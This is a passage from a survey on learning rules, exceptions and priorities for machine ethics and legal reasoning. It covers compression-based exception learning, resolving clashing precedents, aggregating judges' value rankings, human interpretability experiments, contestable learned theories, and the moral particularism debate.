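Muggleton, Srinivasan and Bain (1992), in *Compression, Significance, and Accuracy*, proposed compression as the criterion. A theory, plus a correction for each verdict it gets wrong, is enough to reconstruct the verdicts from the case descriptions. An exception rule is worth adding only if it is shorter than the corrections it makes unnecessary. In their formal version, a Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer) generates the examples from the theory and a set of proofs, and they compare the lengths of its input and output.

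Suppose the theory is "keep every promise" and 64 cases involve a promise. In a simplified code, each correction takes log2 64 = 6 bits, because it must identify one of the 64 cases. If the learner has 16 predicates, each usable with or without `not`, there are 32 possible literals, and each takes log2 32 = 5 bits. An exception for emergencies adds three literals, `not ab(X)`, `ab(X)` and `emergency(X)`, which take 15 bits in total.

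| Emergencies with the verdict "do not keep" | Emergencies with the verdict "keep" | Bits without the exception rule | Bits with it | Add the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 15 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 12 | 15 | no |
| 3 | 0 | 18 | 15 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 24 | 21 | yes |
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 27 | no |

If four wrong labels have nothing in common, no short rule covers them, and the learner can do no better than list them, which takes 24 bits. In experiments in three domains, Muggleton and colleagues found that compression identified more significant rules than other tests did. It also reliably marked the noise they had added as incompressible.

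However, the compression test can confuse exceptions with errors because it only detects whether cases follow a pattern. A genuine emergency that appears only once would not pass as an exception. If a clerk recorded the wrong verdict in every case with rain, the test would accept rain as an exception.

The result also depends on the language bias. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* defines noise as the bits still needed to encode the data once the model is given. The verdicts in emergency cases may therefore look like noise if the learner has no predicate for emergencies. If the learner has 512 predicates instead of 16, each literal takes 10 bits, and the emergency rule needs six supporting cases instead of three.

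Other learners use rougher versions of this test. Shakerin adds a description-length heuristic to FOLD to limit theory size and identify noise. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) scores a theory by the number of examples it classifies correctly minus its size. If size is measured in literals, the emergency exception has to correct at least four cases to improve the score. ILASP makes the same trade-off when every penalty is 1.

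*Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) presents a method that calculates an exact message length and penalizes overly general theories. The method outperformed an earlier description-length score on unbalanced data, including data with only positive or only negative examples. This result is encouraging for learning exceptions, which are usually rare.

### The same facts with opposite verdicts

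No general exception can separate two cases with identical descriptions. For example, a casebase might contain only two cases, both with a promise and an emergency, where one verdict is "keep" and the other is "do not keep".

| Method | Response | Verdict in a third such case |
|---|---|---|
| FOLD | lists the "keep" case by name | do not keep |
| ILASP, with ordinary rules only | learns no rule and pays the penalty for the "keep" case | do not keep |
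| Brave ABA Learning | keeps an extension for each verdict | keep, if one suitable extension is enough |
| GenEth | asks the ethicist for a feature that distinguishes the cases | none yet |
| Reason model of precedent | classifies the casebase as inconsistent | none |

FOLD, ILASP and brave ABA Learning all return a verdict in the third case, but the evidence is evenly split, so a convention built into each method determines the result. GenEth's response is the most useful when a person is available to answer, because identical descriptions with opposite verdicts strongly suggest that a fact is missing. If the ethicist can't find the missing fact, the contradiction remains.

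Real casebases are large and some of their decisions clash, so it is not enough to classify a casebase as inconsistent. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto generalizes the reason model so that it no longer assumes consistency. Each case still creates its usual priority, even if another case creates the opposite one. She shows that later courts can still have consistent obligations.

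### Settling clashes by court and date

Lawyers resolve such clashes according to who decided each case and when. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) formalizes these methods for common law systems. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) refines the definitions and gives the following example of a clash over trade secrets.

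| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | security measures | reverse-engineerable, disclosed to outsiders | plaintiff |
| 2 | security measures, deception | reverse-engineerable | defendant |
| 3 | security measures, deception | reverse-engineerable, disclosed to outsiders | ? |

Under the result model, the plaintiff should win case 3 because it is at least as strong for the plaintiff as case 1, but the defendant should also win because it is at least as strong for the defendant as case 2. The factors alone therefore can't determine the outcome.

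The procedure for a new case is roughly as follows:

1. Collect the relevant earlier cases from courts whose decisions bind the present court.
2. Remove those that a court with the necessary power has overruled.
3. Remove the present court's own decisions that it made *per incuriam*, meaning in ignorance of a binding precedent.
4. Of the remaining cases, follow the most recent one from the highest court.

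In a second example, the English High Court has to decide a case with six relevant precedents, listed here from oldest to newest.

| Precedent | Court | Winner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supreme Court | plaintiff | overruled by precedent 3 |
| 2 | a court below the Supreme Court | plaintiff | binding |
| 3 | Supreme Court | defendant | binding |
| 4 | High Court | plaintiff | *per incuriam*, because it went against precedent 3 |
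| 5 | County Court | defendant | not binding on the High Court |
| 6 | County Court | plaintiff | not binding on the High Court |

Precedents 2 and 3 remain, and the High Court must follow precedent 3 because it comes from the higher court. Counting verdicts would have favored the plaintiff by four to two.

These exceptions to precedent can have exceptions of their own. In the 2025 version, a decision made *per incuriam* cannot overrule anything, so the precedent it seemed to overrule becomes binding again. A court does not decide *per incuriam* if the precedent it ignored had already lost its force.

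Di Florio and colleagues prove that the procedure gives exactly one answer if at least one binding precedent remains and no two remaining precedents from the highest court count as simultaneous. Decisions from the same day or week can count as simultaneous, because a court could not have read the other decision in time. If two such decisions conflict, either verdict is possible. In an earlier model by Gabriel Broughton, a single decision that violated a higher court's precedent prevented the casebase from forcing any new verdict. *Rule based Classifier Models* extends this work by adding the rules on which courts based their decisions.

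The procedure settles which decision has authority, but that decision may still be a mistake. Suppose the Court of Appeal decides for the plaintiff and later, overlooking its own binding precedent, decides a similar case for the defendant. The Court of Appeal may disregard its later decision, but if nothing else is relevant, the High Court has to follow that decision because it is more recent.

Moral judgments have no official hierarchy of this kind. A designer could give priority to senior ethicists or recent verdicts, but would have to explain why the values behind those judgments should prevail.

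### Three judges and no majority ranking

Disagreement about values can look like noise even when every judge is consistent. Suppose three people judge conflicts between keeping a promise, protecting someone's safety and respecting someone's privacy.

| Judge | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | promise | safety | privacy |
| B | safety | privacy | promise |
| C | privacy | promise | safety |

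Judges A and C rank promise above safety, A and B rank safety above privacy, and B and C rank privacy above promise. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, but the three majorities form a cycle, so no single ranking agrees with all of them.

A learner trained on the majority verdicts would have to treat one of them as an error. Exactly three rankings fit two of the three verdicts, those of judges A, B and C. The learner would therefore choose one judge's values by an arbitrary tie-break and report a single mislabeled case. Further verdicts from the same judges would not help. These labels are not random, unlike those that learned weights tolerated well in Alcaraz and colleagues' experiments.

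If three judges ranked three values at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6 percent, would produce such a circle. A method that merges judgments still needs a way to handle these cases.

### Merging rankings or merging attacks

*Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi, 2019) studies this problem in Bench-Capon's value-based frameworks, where one argument's attack on another fails for a judge who ranks the target's value above the attacker's. A group can either merge its members' rankings of values or vote on which attacks succeed.

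Voting on attacks can produce a cycle, which no ranking can represent. For example, an argument based on the promise might attack one based on safety, which attacks one based on privacy, which attacks the first.

| Judge | Successful attacks | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|---|
| A | promise on safety, safety on privacy | promise, privacy |
| B | safety on privacy, privacy on promise | safety, promise |
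| C | privacy on promise, promise on safety | privacy, safety |
| Majority vote on each attack | all three | none |

Each judge accepts two arguments, but the group's attacks form a cycle, so the grounded extension is empty and there is no stable extension. If the judges voted on the arguments instead, each argument would get two votes, and the group would accept all three even though they attack one another.

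Lisowski and colleagues prove that requiring a larger or smaller share of votes does not solve the problem in general. They also derive a broader result from Arrow's impossibility theorem, a central theorem about voting. With three or more values, no rule for merging attacks can do all of the following:

- always return attacks that some ranking of the values explains
- include every attack that all the judges accept
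- decide each attack only by the votes on that attack
- avoid always copying the same judge

Merging the rankings directly always produces a ranking, but the result can depend on comparisons irrelevant to the dispute. The Borda rule, for example, gives a value one point for each value that a judge ranks below it. Suppose three of five judges rank promise first, safety second and privacy last, and the other two rank safety first. Safety beats promise by 7 points to 6 if those two judges put privacy second, but promise wins by 8 points to 7 if they put privacy last.

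If the dispute concerns only promise and safety, all five judges accept the same attacks either way, yet the group's conclusion changes. Lisowski and colleagues prove that with three or more values, any rule that respects unanimity has this problem unless it always copies one judge.

This is a particular problem for learned rankings. If a judge never compared privacy with a promise, several rankings may fit that judge's verdicts equally well. The learner's arbitrary choice among them could then change whether the group ranks promises above safety.

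As a remedy, Lisowski and colleagues propose reconstructing a ranking from each judge's attacks by a fixed procedure and then merging these rankings. For a given framework, the result always corresponds to some ranking and depends only on the judges' attacks. But someone still has to choose the procedure, and the judges have to agree on what the arguments are and which value each one promotes.

The two approaches can also give the same result. In an example about banning diesel cars, three experts ranked four values differently, but the Borda rule and a majority vote on each attack led to the same successful attacks.

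### Keeping a theory for each judge

The alternative is to learn a separate theory for each judge or group, as ILASP has already done for individual car buyers. This takes more data. By the PAC formula, learning separate rankings of ten reasons for five judges would take 910 verdicts on random cases instead of 182, though far fewer would be enough if each judge compared selected pairs of reasons. Pooling similar judges would also reduce the data needed, but someone has to decide which judges to group, and even three members of one group can have rankings that produce a cycle, with majorities putting A above B, B above C and C above A.

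A merged ranking is easier to use, but it doesn't show how much support each priority has. It lists promise above safety whether all 100 judges agreed or 51 outvoted 49, and whether the judges compared the two values or a tie-break ordered them. Publishing the votes for each pair would reveal most of this and show where the merged ranking contradicts a majority, as any ranking must for judges A, B and C.

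Separate theories keep these disagreements visible and show which verdicts everyone shares. They don't determine whose theory should apply in the contested cases. A hospital might let patients choose the theory that governs their own care, but a robot that must either keep a promise or rescue someone can't follow two conflicting theories at once.

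## Whether people can read, check and correct a learned theory

Much of the case for learning rules, exceptions and priorities depends on people being able to read them. Reading a theory can mean predicting its conclusion in a new case, explaining that conclusion, finding a fault in the theory, or repairing the fault. Someone may be able to predict a theory's conclusions without being able to do the other three. Most experiments have tested prediction, a few have tested explanation, and almost none have tested finding or repairing faults.

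### Predicting and explaining verdicts

In 1988, Donald Michie distinguished three levels of machine learning. A weak learner improves its predictions with more data, a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, and an ultra-strong learner teaches it to people, who then do better than they would by studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) endorses ultra-strong learning as a goal because it makes comprehensibility testable by checking whether people can use the theory correctly.

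*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports the first experiment to meet this standard. The 43 participants were cognitive science students who knew Prolog. The task involved a made-up chemical reaction whose rule had the same structure as "grandparent". Of the 22 students who first looked for the rule themselves, only one found it. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven, and 5.24 after reading rules learned by Metagol, an inductive logic programming system. By then they had practiced on a similar test, so a fairer comparison with the 1.76 is the average of 4.33 among the 21 students who saw the rules from the start. That difference is still large, at about 1.15 standard deviations.

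Learned rules can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people a disguised version of tic-tac-toe. One group of 29 saw explanations based on learned rules, and another group of 29 saw only the correct moves. The explanations helped players in positions they could win in two moves (p = 0.028) but hurt them in positions that took three (p = 0.005). The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses. Ai and colleagues estimate from participants' descriptions of their strategies that people could absorb only two to four clauses.

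Those descriptions also show that people can choose the right move without fully explaining the strategy behind it. None of the 86 written answers about three-move wins described the strategy completely and unambiguously, yet people had chosen the right move in 57 percent of these cases. They probably chose correctly more often overall, because the researchers preferred to ask about wrong or hesitant moves.

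Language models could put learned rules into plain words, but this may not be enough for people to understand them. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 144 people learning to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in a circuit. Neither explanations written by language models nor short ones written by experts gave a significant advantage over learning without explanations. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who started well, the experts' explanations helped by about one standard deviation. Three language models had rated the machine-written explanations above handwritten templates from earlier studies, though two of the three had also helped write explanations. Such ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing people. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may write better explanations.

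*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) reports that people understood learned concepts better when taught them in order of increasing complexity. This suggests presenting a default rule before its exceptions.

### Length, new concepts, order and "not"

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured which kinds of complexity slow readers down. The study recruited 900 people online and analyzed responses from 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions. Participants applied rules, written by hand, about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens.

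| Change to the rules | Effect on time per correct answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 s longer |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.6 to 2.4 s longer |
| One more new concept | about 6 s longer |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of defining them separately | 8 to 13 s shorter |

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed. The type of question mattered more. In the experiment on rule length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to say whether changing one fact would change the verdict than to predict a verdict, and their odds of answering correctly were about 80 percent lower. This is worrying for default rules because understanding an exception means knowing which added fact would change the verdict.

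The last two rows of the table are also evidence against nested exceptions, because an exception predicate such as `ab` is a separately defined concept. They suggest that people might read flat rules faster, though flat rules can be harder to edit.

The closest evidence on priorities concerns lists of if-else rules, in which earlier rules override later ones. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and others in which people interpreted unordered rules faster and more accurately than if-else lists. According to Muggleton and colleagues, people in that experiment were also three times as accurate at describing a class in words when the rules were unordered. But the best format depends on the task. In another study that *Visualizing Rule Sets* cites, people who had to find specific conditions did better with if-else text than with trees and tables.

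Little is known about how `not` affects people's understanding of a learned theory. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) cites psychological evidence that people sometimes ignore or forget negation. It recommends that learning systems avoid negation where possible and calls for experiments on learned rules. Negation is hard to avoid in a theory with exceptions.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports experiments in which people judged longer rules more plausible than shorter ones on two datasets. Misunderstanding the word "and" may explain part of this preference, but on the mushroom data it seems to have had other causes as well. People can also find a rule plausible without being able to apply it.

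Psychologists have studied how people reason with defaults, but not with learned theories. *Human nonmonotonic reasoning* (Ford, 2005) reports three studies in which people had considerable difficulty with such reasoning, although familiar categories and subcategories helped. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Elio and Pelletier showing that people often hesitate to apply a default to something that already violates another one. For example, someone who knows that a bird can't fly may doubt that it builds a nest. A logic program still applies the second default unless a rule blocks it, so its readers may predict the wrong verdict.

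Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of whether people understand learned theories with nested exceptions or learned priorities. Metagol's rules in the chemistry experiment contained neither.

### Tracing a default through its exceptions

A small program shows why the results for simpler rules may not carry over. In this version of the promise theory, `only_doctor` means that the person who made the promise is the only doctor nearby.

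    keep(X) :- promise(X), not ab1(X).
    ab1(X)  :- released(X).
    ab1(X)  :- emergency(X), not ab2(X).
    ab2(X)  :- help(X), not ab3(X).
    ab3(X)  :- only_doctor(X).

| Facts besides the promise | ab3 | ab2 | ab1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | no | keep |
| emergency | no | no | yes | do not keep |
| emergency, help | no | yes | no | keep |
| emergency, help, only doctor | yes | no | yes | do not keep |
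| emergency, help, released | no | yes | yes | do not keep |

Each new level of exceptions reverses the verdict, so a reader who stops too early gets it wrong. One exception that holds shows that the default does not apply. To show that it does apply, the reader must check every rule for `ab1` and everything those rules depend on, though with a default they don't have to rule out obstacles that nobody has listed. A computer can print the steps behind one verdict, but these don't show the reader what would happen in other cases.

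The names are a second obstacle, because a reader can't tell from `ab2` that it means "others can deal with the emergency". `ab1` is harder to name because it covers both emergencies and releases. "Excused" would be accurate but vague, and "needed elsewhere" would hide the rule about releases. A plausible but wrong name may be worse than none, as with the filter labels in image networks, because the reader has no reason to look further.

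In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students programs that defined family relations under meaningless names. Students who recognized the relation did better on seven questions about the program.

| Relation | Average score, correct name | Average score, wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 5.75 | 3.08 |

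Recognizing a relation may help people answer questions about it, but answering the questions may also help them recognize it. Asking students to name the relation first did not improve their scores. An invented predicate for "parent" shortened the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three, but it did not help in general. It gave a marginal benefit on that program (p = 0.09), and only when the other names were meaningless and students had not yet tried to name the relation.

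Language models can suggest names for predicates. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, the researchers removed the names from sets of rules and asked seven models to replace them. Three models named every predicate in a set of family relations correctly, while two of the smaller ones got none right. The researchers could not tell whether the names suggested for 24 chemistry predicates were good, and concluded that a domain expert should decide.

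### Where the facts come from

Even a readable rule is only as good as the facts it receives. Most of the experiments in earlier sections started from tables of facts, but real legal cases come as text. Vasileiadis, De Angelis and colleagues, in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Legal Text*, built a pipeline in 2025 that starts from case descriptions:

1. A neural network reads each description and decides which facts are present, for example whether an act caused damage.
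2. ABA Learning, which represents exceptions as attacks on assumptions, learns rules from these facts and the outcomes.
3. For a new case, the network extracts the facts and the learned rules give the verdict.

The researchers tested it on two datasets, one about liability for damage and the other about the hospital-visit benefit used to test HeRO. A language model wrote the case descriptions from tables of facts and outcomes. The researchers used 3,000 cases to train the network and 1,000 to learn the rules.

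On the liability cases, the simplest network had an F1 score of 0.66 for extracting facts, and the verdicts based on those facts scored 0.59. Adapting the network to the legal texts improved these scores by 23 and 33 percent. Using a separate network for each fact added another 2 and 3.5 percent, which would bring the scores to about 0.83 and 0.81.

Most of the errors came from extracting the facts. With the correct facts, the rules alone did much better than the whole pipeline and matched or slightly exceeded a decision tree, given enough examples. On both datasets, the pipeline did better than basic text classifiers but worse than classifiers adapted to the legal texts. On the benefit cases, it came within 5 percent of the best classifier. Real judgments would probably be harder, because a court's text may mention a fact only indirectly or leave it out.

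Vasileiadis and colleagues concede that the learned rules are often hard to follow. One rule defines the exception `c_alpha_29` by eight conditions. The rules were long even when the facts were correct, and extraction errors made them worse because the learner added exceptions to work around the mistakes. A reader would struggle to tell these added exceptions from real ones in the law.

### Finding a fault

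Readable rules can make some faults obvious. Vasileiadis and colleagues illustrate their method with a small theory, apparently learned from made-up labels. Under this theory, someone who breaches a statutory duty must pay for damage unless the breach caused the damage. Anyone who knows what the predicates mean can see that this is backwards. Nobody could see the same mistake by reading a neural network's weights, although testing the network on suitable cases could reveal it.

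Missing exceptions are harder to notice. A reader can understand the rule "Keep every promise" and still not see that it lacks an exception for emergencies. To find such a gap, the reader needs knowledge from outside the theory, such as the official rules that revealed HeRO's missing conditions, or a case in which the verdict seems wrong.

Lage and colleagues' experiment is only indirect evidence on whether people can find faults in a learned theory, because participants checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules, not whether the rules were right. Checking a recommendation took them longer than predicting one but was no less accurate. A more direct test could remove or reverse an exception in a learned theory and measure how many readers notice.

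### Contesting a verdict

People can repair rules by hand, but they may have to change several at once, as with the flat promise rules that FOLD learned. In *Learning to Contest Argumentative Claims*, De Angelis, Proietti and Toni propose letting the learner make the repair instead. A user says whether a particular claim should be accepted or rejected, and the learner revises the theory without changing the verdict on any earlier example.

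In their example, a bank lends to employed people who have had no career breaks:

    loan(X)   ← employed(X), nobreaks(X)
    breaks(X) ← onleave(X)

Here `nobreaks` is an assumption and `breaks` is its contrary. Jo has a job but is on maternity leave, so the theory refuses her a loan. She contests this, and the learner does the following:

1. It makes the rule about leave open to exceptions by adding an assumption, which gives `breaks(X) ← onleave(X), α(X)`.
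2. It treats Jo's loan as a new positive example and records her as an exception, `c_α(X) ← X = jo`.
3. It generalizes the exception to `c_α(X) ← maternity(X)`.

Jo now gets her loan. Bob, who is on another kind of leave, is still refused one, as the earlier examples require.

De Angelis and colleagues tested the method on six datasets. From each, they learned a theory using 90 percent of the examples and then added ten more, one at a time. The added examples were random, so the theory often gave the right verdict on them already. Judging by the times and rule counts, only 16 of the 60 additions required a change to the theory. The table compares the times for those 16.

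| Dataset | Additions that required a change | Repair | Relearning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute | 1 | 0.007 s | 0.04 s |
| Voting | 2 | 0.07–0.19 s | 0.7 s |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 0.4 s | 9 s |
| Autism | 5 | 0.9–1.1 s | 14–15 s |
| Chess endgames | 3 | 1.2–1.7 s | 42–43 s |
| Mushroom | 3 | 11–12 s | 471–552 s |

Repair was therefore about 4 to 48 times faster, and it usually added a single rule. But the whole theory can still be hard to read. For the mushroom data, it contained almost 900 learned rules (the reported totals minus the background facts), or about one for every two training examples, whereas FOLD-SE needed about six.

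### Effects on other cases

A repair can change verdicts that nobody contested. Suppose a theory has an exception for emergencies, and a user wants the verdict changed to "keep" in a case where others are already helping and the friend has traveled a long way. If no earlier emergency involved either fact, an exception based on the help and one based on the friend's journey would both satisfy the user and preserve all the earlier verdicts. But the second would also change the verdict to "keep" for an accident where nobody else can help, if the friend had traveled far enough. The same problem of scope arose when language models wrote exceptions.

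The system that De Angelis and colleagues tested reduces this risk by using the greedy method described earlier, which puts all of a case's known facts into the new rule. In this example, the exception would apply only when others are helping and the friend has traveled far. Few other verdicts would change, but the next person who has others helping and a friend who lives nearby would have to contest their own verdict.

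Retraining a neural network on one more case gives less control, because it can change verdicts on unrelated cases, and even on old training cases, unless the developers add safeguards. With either kind of system, developers can run the old and new versions on a large set of cases and list every verdict that changed. With rules, they can also work out in advance which verdicts could change. In the loan example, these are the verdicts on employed people on maternity leave. De Angelis and colleagues compared repair only with relearning the rules, so their times don't show whether repair is faster than retraining a network.

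Their guarantee covers only the old and new examples, and it requires only one stable extension (an acceptable set of arguments) that fits them all. They did not measure how repairs affected other cases, and no users took part. The method also can't yet handle an objection to a rule itself, or to a verdict in the original training data. If Jo's refusal had been one of the training examples, she could not have contested it, even if the bank had recorded it by mistake.

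## Whether finite rules and priorities can capture judgment

Repairing a theory one case at a time is a good strategy if the repairs eventually become rare, and most researchers who learn rules from cases assume they will. Anderson and Anderson, for example, expected further cases to refine GenEth's driving principle. Moral particularists, however, expect new exceptions to keep appearing, because they don't think good moral judgment depends on principles at all.

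### Dancy's case against principles

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy describes the core of particularism as holism about reasons, the claim that a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. For example, if something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you think you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Dancy holds that looking red is then no reason at all to believe that the thing is red, rather than a reason that has been outweighed.

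He finds the same pattern in reasons for action. The fact that something is illegal usually counts against doing it, but it can count in favor if you want to protest a law that interferes with private life. Wiping someone's brow is considerate, but that is no reason to wipe a torturer's. A promise normally gives you a reason to keep it, but perhaps not if you had earlier promised to break your next three promises.

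If Dancy is right that the same feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another, some learning methods build in a false assumption before training. The reason model of precedent permanently assigns each factor to one side, and in MedEthEx preventing harm can never count against an action. ILASP doesn't need this assumption, since `promise` can appear in one rule for keeping an appointment and in another for skipping it, but it then has to learn the conditions under which each rule applies.

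Dancy doubts that anyone can complete such a list of conditions. We might say a promise is a reason to do what was promised unless the act is immoral. Then we think of a promise made under duress and add another condition. He sees no obvious stopping point, although he concedes that people may run out of counterexamples. He also thinks the finished list would not be a reason, because a condition such as the absence of duress doesn't count in favor of keeping a promise and only enables the promise to count as a reason.

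Selim Berker's seminar handout *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013) distinguishes two steps in reaching a verdict. The first goes from the facts of a case to the reasons, and the second goes from the reasons to the verdict. Dancy thinks nobody can codify either step. His objection therefore applies to learned priorities as well as learned exceptions, even if people supply all the reasons by hand.

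According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Berker replies that if no finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict, it is unclear what it means for a fact to "count in favor" of an action. Particularists could accept such a formula, but Berker thinks this would commit them to many exceptionless principles.

Another difficulty for particularists is that they seem to treat all features alike. In *Turning on Default Reasons*, McKeever and Ridge object that if anything can be a reason in some context, there is no deep difference between pain and shoelace color. Some particularists answer that pain is a reason by default and shoelace color is not, but McKeever and Ridge argue that most versions of this distinction are implausible or don't solve the problem. Anyone who chooses a learner's predicates relies on a similar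 distinction when they include pain and leave out shoelace color.

### Horty's reply

Horty accepts that the same fact can count in different ways, but denies that this rules out principles. He adds two kinds of default to the logic from the first section. One removes another default from consideration, and the other ranks one default above another. The first kind is enough for Dancy's drug example:

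    d1:  looks red                 →  it is red
    d2:  looks red, took the drug  →  it is blue
    d3:  took the drug             →  disregard d1

Without the drug, only d1 applies, so you conclude that the thing is red. With the drug, d3 removes d1, and you conclude from d2 that it is blue. Ranking d2 above d1 would give the same answer, but looking red would still be a reason, though a weaker one, to believe that it is red. With d3, looking red is no reason at all to believe that, as Dancy says. If you also took an antidote, a fourth default could remove d2 and d3, which would restore d1.

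The second kind of default lets priorities depend on the circumstances. Here is a version of the promise theory:

    p1:  promise                      →  keep
    p2:  emergency                    →  do not keep
    p3:  someone's life is at risk    →  p2 outranks p1
    p4:  others are already helping   →  p1 outranks p2
    p5:  you are the only doctor      →  p3 outranks p4

If someone's life is at risk and nobody is helping, p3 gives the emergency priority over the promise. If others are helping, p3 and p4 support opposite rankings, so the verdict could be to keep the promise or to break it. If you are also the only doctor, p5 settles the conflict in favor of p3, and the verdict is to break the promise.

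The defaults determine the ranking and the ranking determines which defaults prevail, which may look circular. The solution, which resembles Reiter's, is to guess a set of defaults, work out the ranking they support, and check that this ranking selects exactly the same set.

In Horty's logic, a finite set of rules can make the same fact count in opposite ways in different cases, so holism alone doesn't establish particularism. The logic also answers Dancy's complaint about enabling conditions. A separate default can remove the promise rule p1 from consideration when there was duress, so the promise itself remains the reason, without a growing list of conditions attached.

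But this doesn't show that the set of rules will ever be complete. I could not write d2 and d3 without knowing how the drug works, and a learner could not find them without cases that involve it. Dancy argues that even if holism is logically compatible with principles, it would be a "cosmic accident" if reasons followed them. His opponents reply that whether it would be an accident depends on what makes actions right or wrong, which holism leaves open.

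McKeever and Ridge also offer a positive argument for principles. People with practical wisdom can reliably judge a wide range of new situations, which McKeever and Ridge think is possible only if there are finitely many kinds of reasons, and finitely many conditions that enable or defeat them in regular ways. Critics answer that even wise people may fail in completely unfamiliar situations. If so, it would be unfair to reject a learned theory just because it fails there too.

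Dancy explains learning from experience differently, comparing a good moral judge to a competent speaker, who knows many uses of the word "and" without reducing them to one core meaning. In his view, an earlier case shows how a feature might matter in a new one, but not that it must. This is closer to HYPO, which finds relevant precedents and leaves the decision to the user, than to a program that turns precedents into binding priorities. A neural network might also learn such a skill from examples, but people could not read the skill as a set of rules.

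### When two weaker reasons win together

A fixed ranking of single reasons has another limit, even if each reason always counts the same way. In Nair and Horty's example, a relative invites Max to a wedding at an inconvenient time. He would not make the trip to see only his aunt Olive or only his aunt Petunia, but he would go to see both. If only the highest-ranked reason counts, the inconvenience must rank above each aunt, so Max wrongly stays at home even when both aunts will be there. Ranking sets of reasons, as the reason model does, allows the two aunts together to outrank the inconvenience. However, this can require much more data, because ten reasons form 1,023 sets, and the rank of a set may not follow from the ranks of its members. Two symptoms might each be a reason to prescribe a drug but together indicate a disease for which the drug is unsuitable. Learning a weight for each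 reason avoids ranking every set, but simply adding the weights would give the wrong answer about these symptoms.

### Cases nobody foresaw

Lawyers face a related problem that doesn't depend on particularism. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann coined the term "open texture" to describe how a concept's definition can never cover every possible case in advance, and H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but the people who wrote it may not have thought about roller skates or toy cars, so someone has to decide whether these count as vehicles.

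New cases can cause the same trouble for a learned theory. Sometimes it is unclear whether an existing predicate applies, for example whether nodding when a friend suggests lunch counts as a promise. Sometimes the theory lacks the predicate it needs. Suppose you made a promise to a friend who has since died. The friend can no longer release you from it, but is no longer waiting for you to keep it either. If no earlier case involved a death, the program will probably apply the ordinary promise rule without warning that this case is unusual.

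Richard Holton, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, thinks that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. He reads "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong". The words "and that's it" mean that no other principle overrides this one in the case at hand. The condition `not ab(X)` resembles this clause, but rules out only exceptions that the program can already derive.

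The work a new feature creates depends on the form of the theory. If people have ranked ten reasons, they can insert an eleventh with at most four well-chosen comparisons. But if the new feature changes how the old reasons count, they may have to reconsider many of the rules. The sample bounds from learning theory don't apply when a new feature appears, because they assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

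An incomplete theory may still be useful. Philosophers distinguish standards, which explain why actions are right, from guides, which help people choose. For example, "buy low and sell high" describes success in the stock market, but "have a diversified portfolio" is better practical advice. A hospital could use a learned theory as a guide to treatment refusals even if no finite theory covers all of morality. Particularists would warn that doctors who rely on it may overlook what is unusual about a patient.

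### Testing whether the exceptions run out

No finite collection of cases can settle whether a finite theory is possible. If cases with identical descriptions always have the same verdict, a list of the cases and their verdicts fits the collection perfectly. Both sides agree that such a list is not a set of moral principles, because it includes irrelevant details and doesn't explain the verdicts. A better test is how the theory changes as people add new kinds of cases.

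| Finding | What it would support |
|---|---|
| New exceptions become rare, and the theory predicts verdicts on unfamiliar kinds of cases | A finite theory is adequate in this area |
| Judges agree on new cases, but the theory keeps needing new exceptions at the same rate | Particularism |
| One new predicate corrects many errors, including errors on cases not used to choose it | The vocabulary was incomplete, but a finite theory may still work |
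| A network predicts verdicts from the same facts much better than any short theory | The verdicts follow a pattern, but it may be too complex to read |

If the judges disagree with one another as often as they disagree with the theory, the theory's errors are not good evidence for particularism. Researchers should also try several learners, because the learning method, rather than the subject, can make a theory grow, as it did on the mushroom data.

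Existing experiments provide little evidence on whether finite rules and priorities can capture judgment. The few new questions in GenEth's test with ethicists all used GenEth's existing vocabulary. Artificial cases are even less informative, because the experimenters generate the verdicts from a finite theory.

### From people's verdicts to what is right

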